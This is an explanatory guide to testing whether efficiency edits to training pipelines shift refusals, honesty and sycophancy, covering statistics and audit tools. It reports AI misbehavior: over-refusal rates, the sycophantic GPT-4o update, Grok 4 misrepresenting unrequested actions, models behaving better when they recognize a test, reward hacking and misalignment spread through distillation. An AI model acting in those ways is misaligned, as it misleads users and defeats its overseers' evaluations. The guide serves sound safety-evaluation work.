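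An accuracy score can hide such reversals because gains and losses partly cancel out, but a high refusal rate leaves few possible gains to offset the losses. If rounding reversed 3% of all outcomes at random, a model that was right on 700 of 1,000 questions would lose 21 correct answers and gain 9, so its accuracy would fall from 70% to 68.8%. A model that refused 980 of 1,000 harmful requests would lose about 29 refusals and gain at most one, so its refusal rate would fall from 98% to about 95.1%. Its harmful answers would more than double, from 20 to about 49. Real rounding errors aren't this evenly spread, but random reversals pull any rate towards 50%, so rates near 100% fall the most.

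Pruning deletes weights, typically those that seem to contribute least. For example, a model might multiply its two inputs by weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and add the results. For the common input (1, 1), deleting the smaller weight changes the output only from 1.0 to 0.9. For the rare input (0, 5), it changes the output from 0.5 to zero. Many pruning methods run the model on sample text to decide which weights matter. If the sample contains no harmful requests, weights that help the model refuse may look useless. An agent that picks this sample, or shortens it to save time, can therefore affect safety even if nothing in the code mentions it. A reviewer can ask for the sample to include harmful requests and unanswerable questions.

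### Training in low precision

Compressing a finished model and training a new one in low precision need different tests. A compressed model comes from the same run as the original, so the team can compare the two request by request. Chang and colleagues found that failure rates correlated at 0.98 when only the order of the post-training data changed. If the compressed model's failure rates correlate with the original's at much less than that, ordinary variation doesn't explain the change.

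No such comparison is possible for low-precision pretraining, because even tiny rounding differences make runs with the same seed diverge, and changing the number format introduces much larger ones from the first step. The team should therefore judge low-precision pretraining like any other edit that needs a new pretraining run, by looking for differences that persist across several runs.

Low precision can also make training ineffective without causing an error. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in language models, can represent only certain values, which are about 0.00012 apart near 0.022. An AdamW update with a learning rate of 0.00002, the starting value in Kim and colleagues' experiments, changes a weight by roughly 0.00002. This is less than half the spacing, so the weight rounds back to its old value, no matter how many such updates follow. Sufficiently small weights do change, because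 the values bfloat16 can represent are closer together near zero. Pipelines avoid this problem by keeping a more precise copy of the weights for the updates, or by rounding up or down at random with probabilities that preserve the average.

An agent might remove the high-precision copy of the weights to save memory. In pretraining, where learning rates are higher, the damage may be modest and show up in the loss. In a stage of refusal training with a low learning rate, many weights would not change, and the model would learn fewer refusals than the settings suggest. Comparing the weights before and after the stage would reveal this in minutes.

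An AI agent speeding up RL may use low precision only for generating answers, the slowest step. The answers then come from a rounded, slightly different version of the model being trained. If the rounded model gives an answer a probability of 2% and the full model gives it 1%, the answer turns up twice as often as it should. Training can correct for this by multiplying the answer's weight in the update by the full model's probability divided by the rounded model's, here one half. A reviewer should check that this correction is there, because each token has its own ratio and the errors build up over a long answer.

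### What a student copies from its teacher

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The student can imitate the teacher's written answers, as in SFT, or match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which gives it much more information per token. Both methods take far less compute than repeating the teacher's training.

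The obvious risk of distillation is that the student learns only what the data shows. If an agent collects a teacher's solutions to mathematics problems, the data will contain no refusals or admissions of ignorance, and training on it can weaken the student's existing tendency to produce them. A less obvious risk is that the student picks up behavior that doesn't appear in the data.

Cloud and colleagues (2025) named this subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they prompted a teacher to display a trait, for example by telling it that it was obsessed with cats, and then had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student trained on these numbers sometimes acquired the trait, even though the numbers contained no reference to it. In Cloud and colleagues' best-known case, a student trained on an owl-loving teacher's numbers named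 the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. They also found that misaligned teachers could pass on their misalignment, and that traits could pass through code and written reasoning as well as through numbers.

The effect did not appear when teacher and student came from different base models. A model with two weights shows why a common starting point matters. It predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both teacher and student start with weights (1, 1). The teacher's weights then change to (1, 3), which gives it a trait, a response of 3 instead of 1 to the input (0, 1). On the unrelated input (1, 1), the teacher now outputs 4 and the student outputs 2. Training the student by gradient descent to output 4 on that input raises both of its weights equally, to (2, 2). Its response to (0, 1), an input absent from its training, therefore rises from 1 to 2, halfway to the teacher's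 3.

Another student starts with weights (5, 1). It answers 6 on the input (1, 1), so training it to answer 4 lowers its weights to (4, 0). Its response to (0, 1) falls from 1 to 0, away from the teacher's, so the same data spreads the trait to one student but not the other.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version for small steps. If the teacher has moved from the shared starting point by Δ, the student's first step in imitating its outputs is approximately

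step = η · JᵀJΔ,

where η is the learning rate and the matrix J describes how the outputs change with each weight. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own movement is η|JΔ|², which is never negative. The student therefore can't start by moving away from the teacher, whatever inputs they use.

How often this happens in practice is less certain. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through a service that doesn't disclose its fine-tuning method, and also in Qwen2.5-7B. Other researchers found it in Gemma-3-4B. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to fine-tuning with LoRA instead of training all the weights. The proof doesn't require LoRA, but it guarantees only the direction of the first step, not that the change is large enough to notice, so the proof and the paper could both be right. A team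 that distills with LoRA from a model of the same family has the most reason to test for inherited traits. Repeating a small run with full fine-tuning would show whether LoRA makes a difference.

Agents are likely to create these conditions, because an agent that needs training data will often generate it with whatever strong checkpoint is available, perhaps one that an earlier experiment optimised heavily for a single score. That checkpoint may share its starting weights with the student, and a reviewer who reads or filters its output might find nothing wrong. The reviewer should therefore ask which model generated the data and what that model was trained from, then run the refusal and honesty tests on both the teacher and the student.

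## Setting up a fair comparison

An efficiency change could shift refusals or honesty in any of the ways described so far, and reading the code rarely settles whether it does. The team has to train models with and without the change and compare their behavior, in this order:

1. State the behavior to measure and the largest shift the team would accept.
2. Train several models with the old pipeline (the control arm) and several with the new one (the changed arm).
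3. Match the arms on loss or on computing power.
4. Vary the seed within both arms.
5. Test every model on the same prompts and compare the difference with the limit set at the start.

### Setting the margin

The margin is the largest acceptable shift. A team that picks it after seeing the results can always find a reason to call the shift small. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found no margin stated in advance for any of them.

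The right margin depends on how often the old models fail. A rise of two percentage points means 20% more harmful answers if the old models answer 10% of harmful requests, but three times as many if they answer 1%.

Each behavior also needs its own margin, because an overall safety score can hide large shifts. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, with and without scaffolds (programs that break a task into steps or share it among several copies of a model). One scaffold lowered the combined safety score by 7.3 points, but on the sycophancy questions it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

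### The control arm

The control arm needs more than one model from the old pipeline. Most teams already have one, but a single model doesn't show how much the pipeline's results vary. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that the variation from retraining was about twice the usual error bar, which covers only the choice of test questions.

The control models should go through everything the changed models do, except the change itself. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested whether training on insecure code makes models misbehave in general. Because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's alignment a little, they fine-tuned a second set of models on secure code and counted only the difference between the two sets. Similarly, if an agent adds a training stage, the control models need the same amount of ordinary training.

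How to match the arms depends on what the team plans to do with the savings. If it wants an equally good model for less money, it should match the arms on loss and give the changed arm a shorter run. The learning rate schedule should end with that run, because stopping a longer schedule early would leave the rate too high. If the team wants a better model for the same money, it should match the arms on computing power. The changed models will then usually be more capable, which might itself explain a difference in refusals.

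A fair comparison can use different settings for the old and new pipelines. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small models on two versions of a dataset and found that a slightly higher learning rate reversed which version looked better. They argue for judging each version at its own best settings. An agent may have tuned the new pipeline over thousands of runs, so the team should put similar effort into tuning the old one.

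Matching on loss also requires the loss to be genuine. While developing the experiments for *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) got a remarkably low loss because a faulty normalization routine let the model use information from the next token. Tests on narrower networks missed the fault. It appeared only in tests at the full width used in the experiments that altered later tokens and checked whether earlier predictions changed.

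Each new seed should change both the starting weights and the data order, which takes no extra compute. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of the loss across five runs was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. The original and modified training setups both need several seeds because a change can affect the spread between runs as well as the average. For example, a higher learning rate might eliminate refusals in some runs but not in others.

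### Branching or retraining

The team can retrain every model from scratch or branch, which means training several copies from one shared checkpoint. Branching requires much less training. Lu and colleagues trained six copies of a checkpoint on different final text, which took 52 billion tokens of pretraining, counting the shared checkpoint once, compared with 297 billion for six separate runs.

Branching also reduces the variation between models. Chang and colleagues measured three sources of variation in failure rates among models trained on the same data. The pretraining run contributed a standard deviation of 2.7 points, the post-training seed 2.1 and sampling the answers 0.15. Models that branch after pretraining differ only by the last two sources, so comparing them can detect smaller shifts.

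However, branching can detect only what a change does after the branch point. It can't test a new initialization, and switching optimizers halfway through pretraining could cause a mismatch that a full run with the new optimizer would avoid. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) warn that continuing from a checkpoint may measure a different effect from the one researchers want to measure. They give the example of privacy research that replaces a single pass of pretraining with several passes of fine-tuning, which overestimates how much private data a model leaks.

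The best place to branch is therefore just before the change takes effect. A team can test a new SFT setting by starting from a finished pretrained model, and a new data order for the last 10% of pretraining by starting from a checkpoint at 90%. Changes to the initialization or the main optimizer need full runs. A branched result might hold only for that checkpoint, so repeating the comparison from a second checkpoint is worthwhile if the team has one.

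### How many runs

A statistical test has two error rates. The level is the chance of a false alarm when the change has no effect, and power is the chance of detecting a real shift of a given size. For a 5% level and 80% power, each arm needs about

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between single models and d is the shift to detect. With Chang and colleagues' figure of 3.44 points for models with a billion weights, a 5-point shift needs 2 × 11.8 × 7.85 / 25 = 7.4, or 8 runs per arm.

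| Shift to detect | Runs per arm, retrained from scratch (σ = 3.44) | Runs per arm, branched after pretraining (σ = 2.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 8 | 3 |
| 2 points | 47 | 18 |
| 1 point | 186 | 70 |

The formula treats σ as known. If the team must estimate σ from the same runs, 8 runs per arm give only 77% power, so the team needs 9 per arm, and the 3 in the last column becomes 4.

This many runs would take a lot of compute for larger models. Chang and colleagues cite a project in which each run of a 7-billion-weight model took 15,000 processor-hours. At that rate, comparing two arms would take 240,000 processor-hours with 8 runs per arm and 1.4 million with 47.

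Adding test prompts takes much less compute than adding training runs, but it can't replace them. With 500 prompts and a 10% failure rate, the sampling error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 500), or 1.3 points. Combined with the 3.44-point scatter between models, the error for a single model is √(3.44² + 1.3²), or about 3.7 points. Using 50,000 prompts would lower this by only 7%, to 3.44 points, while training a second model in each arm would lower it by 29%.

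Repeating the whole pipeline improves an estimate of the average failure rate more than repeating only post-training. In Chang and colleagues' data, the estimate is within 2.93 points with one pretraining run and four post-training seeds, and within 2.43 points with two pretraining runs and one post-training seed each.

A team should measure σ on its own pipeline, because 3.44 isn't universal. It comes from models that failed about half of the disguised requests by the judge's count, and σ is probably smaller for models that rarely fail. For harmless requests, where the concern is over-refusal, the same models had a σ of 4.51 points, so detecting a 5-point shift would take 13 runs instead of 8. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, the number of seeds needed for one measure fell from five to one when the training data grew from 460 to 960 hours.

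An estimate of σ from only a few runs is also rough. With six runs, the true value could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate, and the number of runs needed grows with the square of σ. Pooling several arms can improve the estimate. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares 54 tokenizers, with extra seeds for only five, and estimates the scatter from those five combined.

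A team can reuse the same control models for many comparisons, as long as nothing else in the pipeline changes. With 24 control models, each new change needs only 5 runs to detect a 5-point shift. But an unusual set of control models will bias every comparison in the same direction.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't show safety

Suppose a team trains three models per arm from scratch and plans to accept the change if the test finds no significant difference. With σ = 3.44, the arms' mean failure rates would have to differ by about 7.8 points to reach significance. A change that really adds 5 points to the failure rate would be accepted about seven times in ten. Training fewer models would make the team more likely to accept a harmful change.

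A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It starts by assuming that the change makes the behavior worse by at least the margin, and the change passes only if the data rule that out. In practice, the team calculates an upper limit for the true shift,

upper limit = observed worsening + t × standard error,

and accepts the change if the limit is below the margin. For a 5% risk of passing a change that is exactly as bad as the margin, t is about 1.65 with many runs and larger with few.

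For example, suppose eight changed models fail one point more often on average than eight control models. The standard error is 3.44 × √(2/8), or 1.72 points, and the critical t value is 1.76, so the upper limit is about 4.0 points. The change passes with a margin of 5 points and fails with a margin of 2, although an ordinary test would find no significant difference in either case. Reporting the limit itself can be useful because readers can then apply their own margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this in a study of whether models can describe their own computation.

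If the change is harmless, a non-inferiority test with 80% power needs 6 runs per arm for a 5-point margin and 37 for a 2-point margin. If the change worsens the behavior by one point, these numbers rise to 10 and 147. A change should pass the test for every behavior on the list. If three tests each have 80% power and are independent, a harmless change passes all three only 51% of the time, so testing several behaviors takes more runs than testing one.

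When samples are large, even tiny differences become statistically significant in ordinary tests. With about 60,000 scored answers, Gringras found that two scaffolds each lowered safety scores by 0.8 points. Both drops were statistically significant but within the 2-point margin set in advance.

When the team compares two fixed models, such as an original and its compressed version, the number of test questions matters instead of the number of runs. Singh's formula for it is

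questions = (1.645 + 0.84)² · p / m²,

where p is the share of questions on which exactly one model is right and m is the margin. Singh compared two compressed versions of a 7-billion-weight model on 1,000 mathematics questions. Their scores differed by only 0.58 points, but p was 17.7%, so a 2-point margin requires 2,730 questions. Singh presents this as the number for showing equivalence in both directions with 80% power, but the formula actually gives that power for a non-inferiority test. For equivalence it gives about 60%, and 80% would take roughly 3,800 questions.

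### Twenty changes at once

Agents propose many changes, which makes false alarms more likely. If a team runs independent tests at the 5% level on 20 harmless changes, the chance that at least one looks harmful is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Testing each change at the 0.25% level keeps that chance just under 5%, but detecting a 5-point shift then takes 15 runs per arm instead of 8.

A less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, limits the expected share of false alarms among the changes it flags. It ranks the changes by p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the change had no effect. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 5% × k/20, and flags the k changes with the smallest p-values.

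With non-inferiority tests, the same arithmetic applies to a more serious mistake, which is accepting a change that makes the model unacceptably worse. If 20 changes were each exactly as bad as the margin, the chance of accepting at least one would be 64%.

Small shifts in behavior can also add up unnoticed. If each of 20 changes raises the failure rate by half a percentage point, the total increase is 10 points. Detecting one such shift would take 744 runs per arm, so every change would probably pass. The total would be smaller if some changes lowered the failure rate, but an agent may keep making similar changes, such as raising the learning rate, that all shift it in the same direction.

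Medical researchers call this problem bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a company that keeps updating a diagnostic program. Each update lowered one of two accuracy measures by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25 points, and the two measures switched places with every update. The regulator allowed a 5-point margin. When it compared each update only with the latest approved version, both measures ended up well below their starting values.

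Comparing each update with every previously approved version controlled the drift. Comparing it only with the first version did not work well, because the program could improve and then lose its gains without falling far below the starting point. A team should therefore keep the original control arm and also compare new models with the best pipeline since then. Testing the whole stack against the original is practical because four runs per arm are enough to detect a 10-point shift.

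Testing changes together can also save runs. Sengupta studied five changes, including Muon and a gate on the attention output, using 16 of the 32 possible combinations and two seeds for each. Each change was on in half of the runs, so 16 models with it could be compared to 16 without it. Testing the changes one at a time with the same precision would have taken 96 runs instead of 32. If refusal rates scattered by 3.44 points, this design could detect shifts of about 3.4 points from each of the five changes.

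Because it tests only half of the combinations, the design can't separate the effect of two changes acting together from the effect of the other three acting together. Sengupta measured only loss, in models that used about 51 million weights per token, and the gains from the individual changes mostly added up. The exception was the gate, which lowered the loss by 0.019 on its own but made almost no difference on average across the combinations. It is unknown whether effects on refusals add up in the same way.

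### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

Most teams will want to run these comparisons on small models, which often works for loss. König and colleagues cite a project that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-weight model from runs that used a thousandth of the computing power. But they also note that small runs alone can't show whether a result holds at larger scale, and that small models can't be used to study behaviors that appear only in large ones.

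Emergent misalignment may be one of those behaviors. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each. Only two, with 235 billion and 671 billion weights, became broadly misaligned with both seeds. Three others did so with only one seed. A team that tested the same data on an 8-billion-weight model would probably have concluded that the data was harmless. The size threshold isn't fixed, however. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier experiment with medical data in which a 32-billion-weight model became misaligned about 42% of the time and its 8-billion-weight relative at most 9%.

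Small models can also exaggerate a problem. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports an RL experiment in which chat models with about 2 billion weights learned to exploit users harmfully, while larger chat models mostly did not. But two 7-billion-weight models without safety training behaved like the smallest chat models, so the difference seems to come from safety training rather than size. Results from a small model with weak safety training are therefore a poor guide to how a large model with strong safety training would behave.

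Results from even a fairly large model can fail to hold at other sizes. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) taught a 120-billion-weight model during midtraining that bad behavior belongs only in a specially marked context. After fine-tuning on harmful advice, the model was misaligned on other topics 17% of the time, compared with 41% for a control model. The benefit did not reliably carry over to models of 30 billion and 550 billion weights from the same family. The researchers suspect that the method is sensitive to training settings, so better tuning at each size might have helped.

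A small model may also fail so often that it has little room to get worse. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, models with 150 million weights failed 78% of the disguised requests by the judge's count, compared with 49% for models with a billion weights.

Wang and colleagues found that small models predict loss better when trained with a very low learning rate. The small models' ranking of 23 data recipes then agreed almost perfectly with the ranking from larger, fully tuned models. Using such a low learning rate is probably a bad idea for refusal tests, because the learning rate itself affects refusals.

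A behavioral shift in small models is a good reason to investigate an efficiency change, but finding no shift is weak evidence that the change is safe. Running the comparison at two or three model sizes is more informative, especially if the shift grows with size.

### When only one full-size run is affordable

With one old model and one new one, a test can detect only large shifts. If the scatter is 3.44 points, the two failure rates must differ by about 9.5 points for the difference to be significant. The new model would have to fail about 3 points less often than the old one to pass a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin. A team with only these two full-size models can't show from them alone that a change is harmless.

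Repeating post-training with different seeds helps somewhat and requires no new pretraining. With many post-training seeds for each model, the scatter falls towards 2.7 points and the smallest detectable difference falls to about 7.5 points.

The team also needs to estimate how much results vary between training runs at full size. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that needs little compute. The researchers took a 1.6-billion-weight model at 90% of its training and finished it three times on different data. The average benchmark score varied by only 0.1 points. This probably underestimates the variation between full runs, because the three models shared most of their training. Refusals may also vary more than benchmark averages.

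Another approach is to measure variation between seeds only at the smallest model size, as in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026). With three runs, a 95% interval around the average extends 4.30 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96, so this approach works best for large effects.

One training run can test some kinds of changes to the training data together. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) put ten experiments into a single run of 210 billion tokens, including deliberate poisoning and leaked test questions. The experiments altered 1.8% of the data in total, and each had its own test. To check that the experiments didn't affect one another, they first tried them while briefly continuing training from an existing checkpoint. They also reproduced five earlier results that had come from separate runs. The method doesn't work for a new optimizer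 or initialization, because either one affects the whole model and leaves no control within the run.

For such changes, the team can run the comparison several times, at the largest model size its compute budget allows, and use the results to write down the range of failure rates it expects from the full-size model. The team would have reason to hold the model back and investigate if its failure rate fell outside that range, but a rate inside the range would not rule out a shift of several points.

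## Choosing tests that can reveal a changed disposition

A comparison with many runs will still miss a change in behavior if none of its tests measure that behavior. OpenAI learned this in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, passed the company's checks but flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that combined several candidate improvements, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their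 anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI made this change to improve the model's answers, not to make training more efficient. But its developers test many small adjustments separately, combine them and then evaluate the combined model, and a team might handle an agent's edits in the same way.

The new model generally did well on tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. OpenAI's safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, and no launch test tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related issues. In a small trial, users seemed to like the model. That trial was unlikely to reveal sycophancy because it measured users' approval, which the update had partly trained the model to win. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the good results with users.

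OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to letting behavior problems block a launch even when user trials look good. A team reviewing an agent's edits can adopt a similar rule against judging a behavior only by a signal that training also rewards.

### Refusal and over-refusal

A refusal test needs plainly harmful requests, disguised harmful ones, and harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Three public datasets cover these. StrongREJECT contains harmful requests that a tester can send directly or in disguise, WildJailbreak has more elaborate disguises, and XSTest includes harmless requests that sound dangerous.

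Leaving one out can make a model look much better than it is. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three pretrained models to refuse, using SFT, SFT with written reasoning about whether each request is safe, and ORPO, a relative of DPO. These are some of their results:

| Model | Unsafe answers, StrongREJECT | Unsafe answers, WildJailbreak | Over-refusal, XSTest |
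|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before this training | 65.5% | 55.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, SFT with reasoning | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, ORPO | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |

SFT nearly halved Llama's unsafe answers on StrongREJECT, but the model also began refusing most of the harmless requests. Its StrongREJECT score for safe answers minus over-refusals fell from 28.5 points to 6.1, so the model had mostly learned to refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The gap between the two Gemma models is 8 points on StrongREJECT and 35 on WildJailbreak. ORPO used a different selection of training data, so the table is not a reliable way to compare the training methods.

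For a larger test set, a team could copy Chang and colleagues, who combined seven public sources into 1,240 plain harmful requests, 3,212 disguised ones and 1,774 harmless ones. They removed requests that overlapped with the safety training data, because a model may have memorized how to answer those. Producing and judging 20 answers to every request took under two processor-hours per model, compared with about 745 to pretrain one, so there is little reason to limit this part of the audit to save compute.

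Building the test set from the old model's known failures would be a mistake. A new pretraining run changes which requests a model fails, so almost any retrained model would look safer than the old one on those requests. Relying on a single way of disguising requests is also risky. When one disguise beat another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed in 25% of comparisons with a separate run on the same data, but in only 2% of comparisons within the same run.

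In all of these sets, the model answers a single message and that answer is scored, so they can't show whether a model gives in after ten turns of persuasion.

### Honesty, sycophancy and admitted ignorance

Testing honesty under pressure requires knowing what the model believes, because a false answer may be a mistake. The public benchmark MASK uses neutral questions to establish what the model believes, then compares those answers with what it says in a situation that encourages a false statement. This separates lies from mistakes, but it doesn't cover lies about the model's own actions, such as claiming to have run a test that it skipped.

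A simple test for sycophancy is to add a wrong hint to a question and see whether the answer changes, as Soubki and colleagues did with arithmetic. A program can score this test without a judge. But the GPT-4o update also encouraged people's anger and impulsive plans, which a hint test doesn't cover. Testing for that kind of sycophancy requires conversations about personal matters, which are harder to score. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, even the ranking of six models by sycophancy depended on the scoring method.

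SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, is a good test of whether a model admits ignorance because its grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reviewer should look at the share of answers in all three categories, since a model could avoid every error by not attempting any questions. SimpleQA's questions all have answers, so the team should add some that don't, like the mathematics problems with missing information in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*.

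The best current test for reward-seeking is Højmark and colleagues' method of giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what its grader rewards. It requires fine-tuning two extra copies of each model, so most teams will run it only for changes to RL. It also doesn't show whether a model would exploit a flaw in a real grader. To find that out, a team has to watch the model work on a long task.

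### Automated audits with Petri

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for automated audits, in October 2025, and later handed its development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. A Petri audit uses three language models: an auditor, a target (the model under test) and a judge. It works like this:

1. A person writes a seed, a short instruction describing a situation to explore.
2. The auditor invents the details and talks to the target over many turns, playing the user and simulating the results of any tools.
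3. The auditor can rewind the conversation and try a different approach.
4. The judge reads the transcript and scores it for traits such as deception, sycophancy and cooperation with misuse.

In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each ran 181 seeds once against every target, and three judges from different companies scored the 362 transcripts per target. Grok 4 repeatedly took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when the auditor asked, a pattern that single questions can't reveal.

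Petri's scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because the average depends on how many seeds can elicit a behavior. Suppose only 5 of the 181 seeds can provoke a certain lie, and a change raises the score on each by 0.2. The average rises by 0.2 × 5/181, or less than 0.006. A reviewer should compare scores seed by seed and run the relevant seeds more than once. Bloom, a companion tool, examines one chosen behavior in more depth.

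Because the auditor improvises, two audits of the same model will also differ. Both arms need the same versions of the same seeds, auditors and judges. More conversations reduce the noise between audits but can't replace additional training runs.

For long agent tasks, Meridian Labs offers an add-on called Dish. It runs the target inside the real software that surrounds a coding agent, including the system prompt (the standing instructions) and tools, while the auditor plays the user. Meridian Labs argues that behavior under Dish is closer to what the agent would do in real use. Dish covers only coding agents, and small trial models may be too weak to finish the tasks, so a team may be unable to test this behavior until it has a fairly large model.

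### Which stage to test

A team should test after pretraining, after SFT and after a standard further round of training. A newly pretrained model has hardly learned to refuse, so its refusal rate means little. But it can choose between two actions in a short scenario, as Tice and colleagues' models did. A large difference in choices between models trained with and without the efficiency change is a warning before the team starts post-training.

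After SFT, the team should run the full test set. Passing it isn't enough, because Lu and colleagues' models refused almost equally often at this point, but the same DPO then reduced their refusals by very different amounts. The team should also give every model in both arms the same extra round of training and test again. This round should stay the same across audits, even if the pipeline's last stage changes. It should contain no safety data, because ten examples of refusals were enough to repair the damage in Guo and colleagues' experiment.

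Later training can hide a problem as well as expose one. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by fine-tuning it on insecure code. Training it further on about 120 examples of secure code cut misaligned answers on their main test to 0.1%. Training it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, cut them to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviors were still more common than before the insecure-code training, even after more of this corrective training. A team that tested only the finished model could miss such a fault.

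### When the judge is wrong

Most of these tests use a language model to label the answers, and its labeling errors can be larger than the shift a team is looking for. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, an audit of WildGuard's labels lowered the estimated average failure rate from 0.528 to 0.278.

For the audit, two of the researchers labeled 400 answers by hand without seeing WildGuard's labels. WildGuard had caught 98% of the real failures, but only 53% of the answers it flagged were real failures. The researchers corrected the average by taking the failure rate based on WildGuard's labels for each source of requests and multiplying it by the share of flagged answers that were real failures.

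That correction works for an average over many models, but it can mislead a team comparing two pipelines. If p is the true failure rate, the judge reports

reported rate = r·p + f·(1 − p),

where r is the share of real failures it flags and f is the share of safe answers it flags by mistake. In this audit r was about 0.98 and f about 0.37. If both are the same for the two arms, the reported difference is r − f, or about 0.61, times the true one. A real rise from 30% to 35% would appear as a rise of 3 points, which might slip under a margin of 4. Multiplying both reported rates by 0.53 would shrink it further, to 1.6 points. Solving the equation for p instead gives

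p = (reported rate − f) / (r − f),

which recovers the full 5 points.

The judge's error rates may also differ between the two arms. Suppose an edit makes refusals longer and more apologetic, and the judge wrongly flags 42% of safe answers instead of 37%. With a true failure rate of 30%, the reported rate rises by 3.5 points even though the model refuses just as often. Chang and colleagues found no evidence that WildGuard's precision varied between data recipes, but they had only about 16 labeled answers per recipe. The safest approach is to label a sample from each arm by hand and estimate r and f for each arm separately.

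A second judge can help a team choose which answers to label. In an earlier audit of 1,200 answers, WildGuard and another judge, Qwen3Guard, were right 91% to 95% of the time when they agreed. When they disagreed, WildGuard was right only about 40% of the time. A team can therefore label a larger share of the disagreements, as long as it weights them by their actual frequency.

Human labels have errors too. In another set of 1,200 answers, the two researchers disagreed 152 times about whether an answer was a refusal or harmless compliance, and in 145 of those cases the same researcher called it a refusal. Each labeler should label answers from both arms without knowing which arm an answer came from.

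### When the model recognizes a test

Capable models sometimes notice that they are being tested and behave better than they would in real use. This can distort a comparison even if both arms take the same test. Suppose models misbehave 10% of the time when they think a situation is real and 2% of the time when they think it's a test. If an edit raises the share of tests they recognize from 20% to 60%, measured misbehavior falls from 8.4% to 5.2%. The new pipeline looks safer, but users would see no improvement. Test recognition is therefore worth measuring separately in both arms.

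Anthropic has tried to make Petri's tests harder for models to recognize. It distinguishes clues in the scenario itself, such as giving a model unusual authority, from clues in a clumsy simulation, such as a tool that returns inconsistent results. Removing the scenario clues would often defeat the purpose of the test. To reduce the simulation clues, Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that sends unrealistic auditor messages back for revision. Together, these changes reduced the rate at which Claude models said they were in a test by a median of 47%. A model can also recognize a test without saying so, and nobody knows how much the changes reduced that.

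Making the tests more realistic also led several models to take fewer surprising actions on their own initiative, apparently because the opportunities came later and among ordinary details, where the models missed or ignored them. A lower score on a more realistic test therefore doesn't necessarily mean better behavior.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how often a judge shown an audit and a real conversation mistook the audit for the real one. In tests of reward hacking, giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised that rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, where 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. Whether a model recognizes a test may have little effect on reward hacking, or the model may still have recognized these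 tests from the remaining clues.

Sycophancy audits are harder to disguise as ordinary use. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that better wording made individual messages more realistic but not whole conversations, because the harmful scenarios and the unnatural way the conversations developed were still noticeable.

### Looking for changes nobody thought to test

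A fixed test set covers only the behaviors somebody thought of. Researchers can look for other changes with model diffing, which compares two models' activations (the numbers each layer computes for each token). It works best when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other.

The simplest approach is to run both models on the same text, subtract one set of activations from the other and average the differences. Effects specific to one sentence tend to cancel out, leaving a direction in which fine-tuning has shifted the model. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method that translates this direction into related words. The method then adds the direction to the activations while the model writes, a technique called steering, to exaggerate whatever the model has learned.

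Another method works on the scores the models give to possible next tokens:

amplified score = new score + α · (new score − old score).

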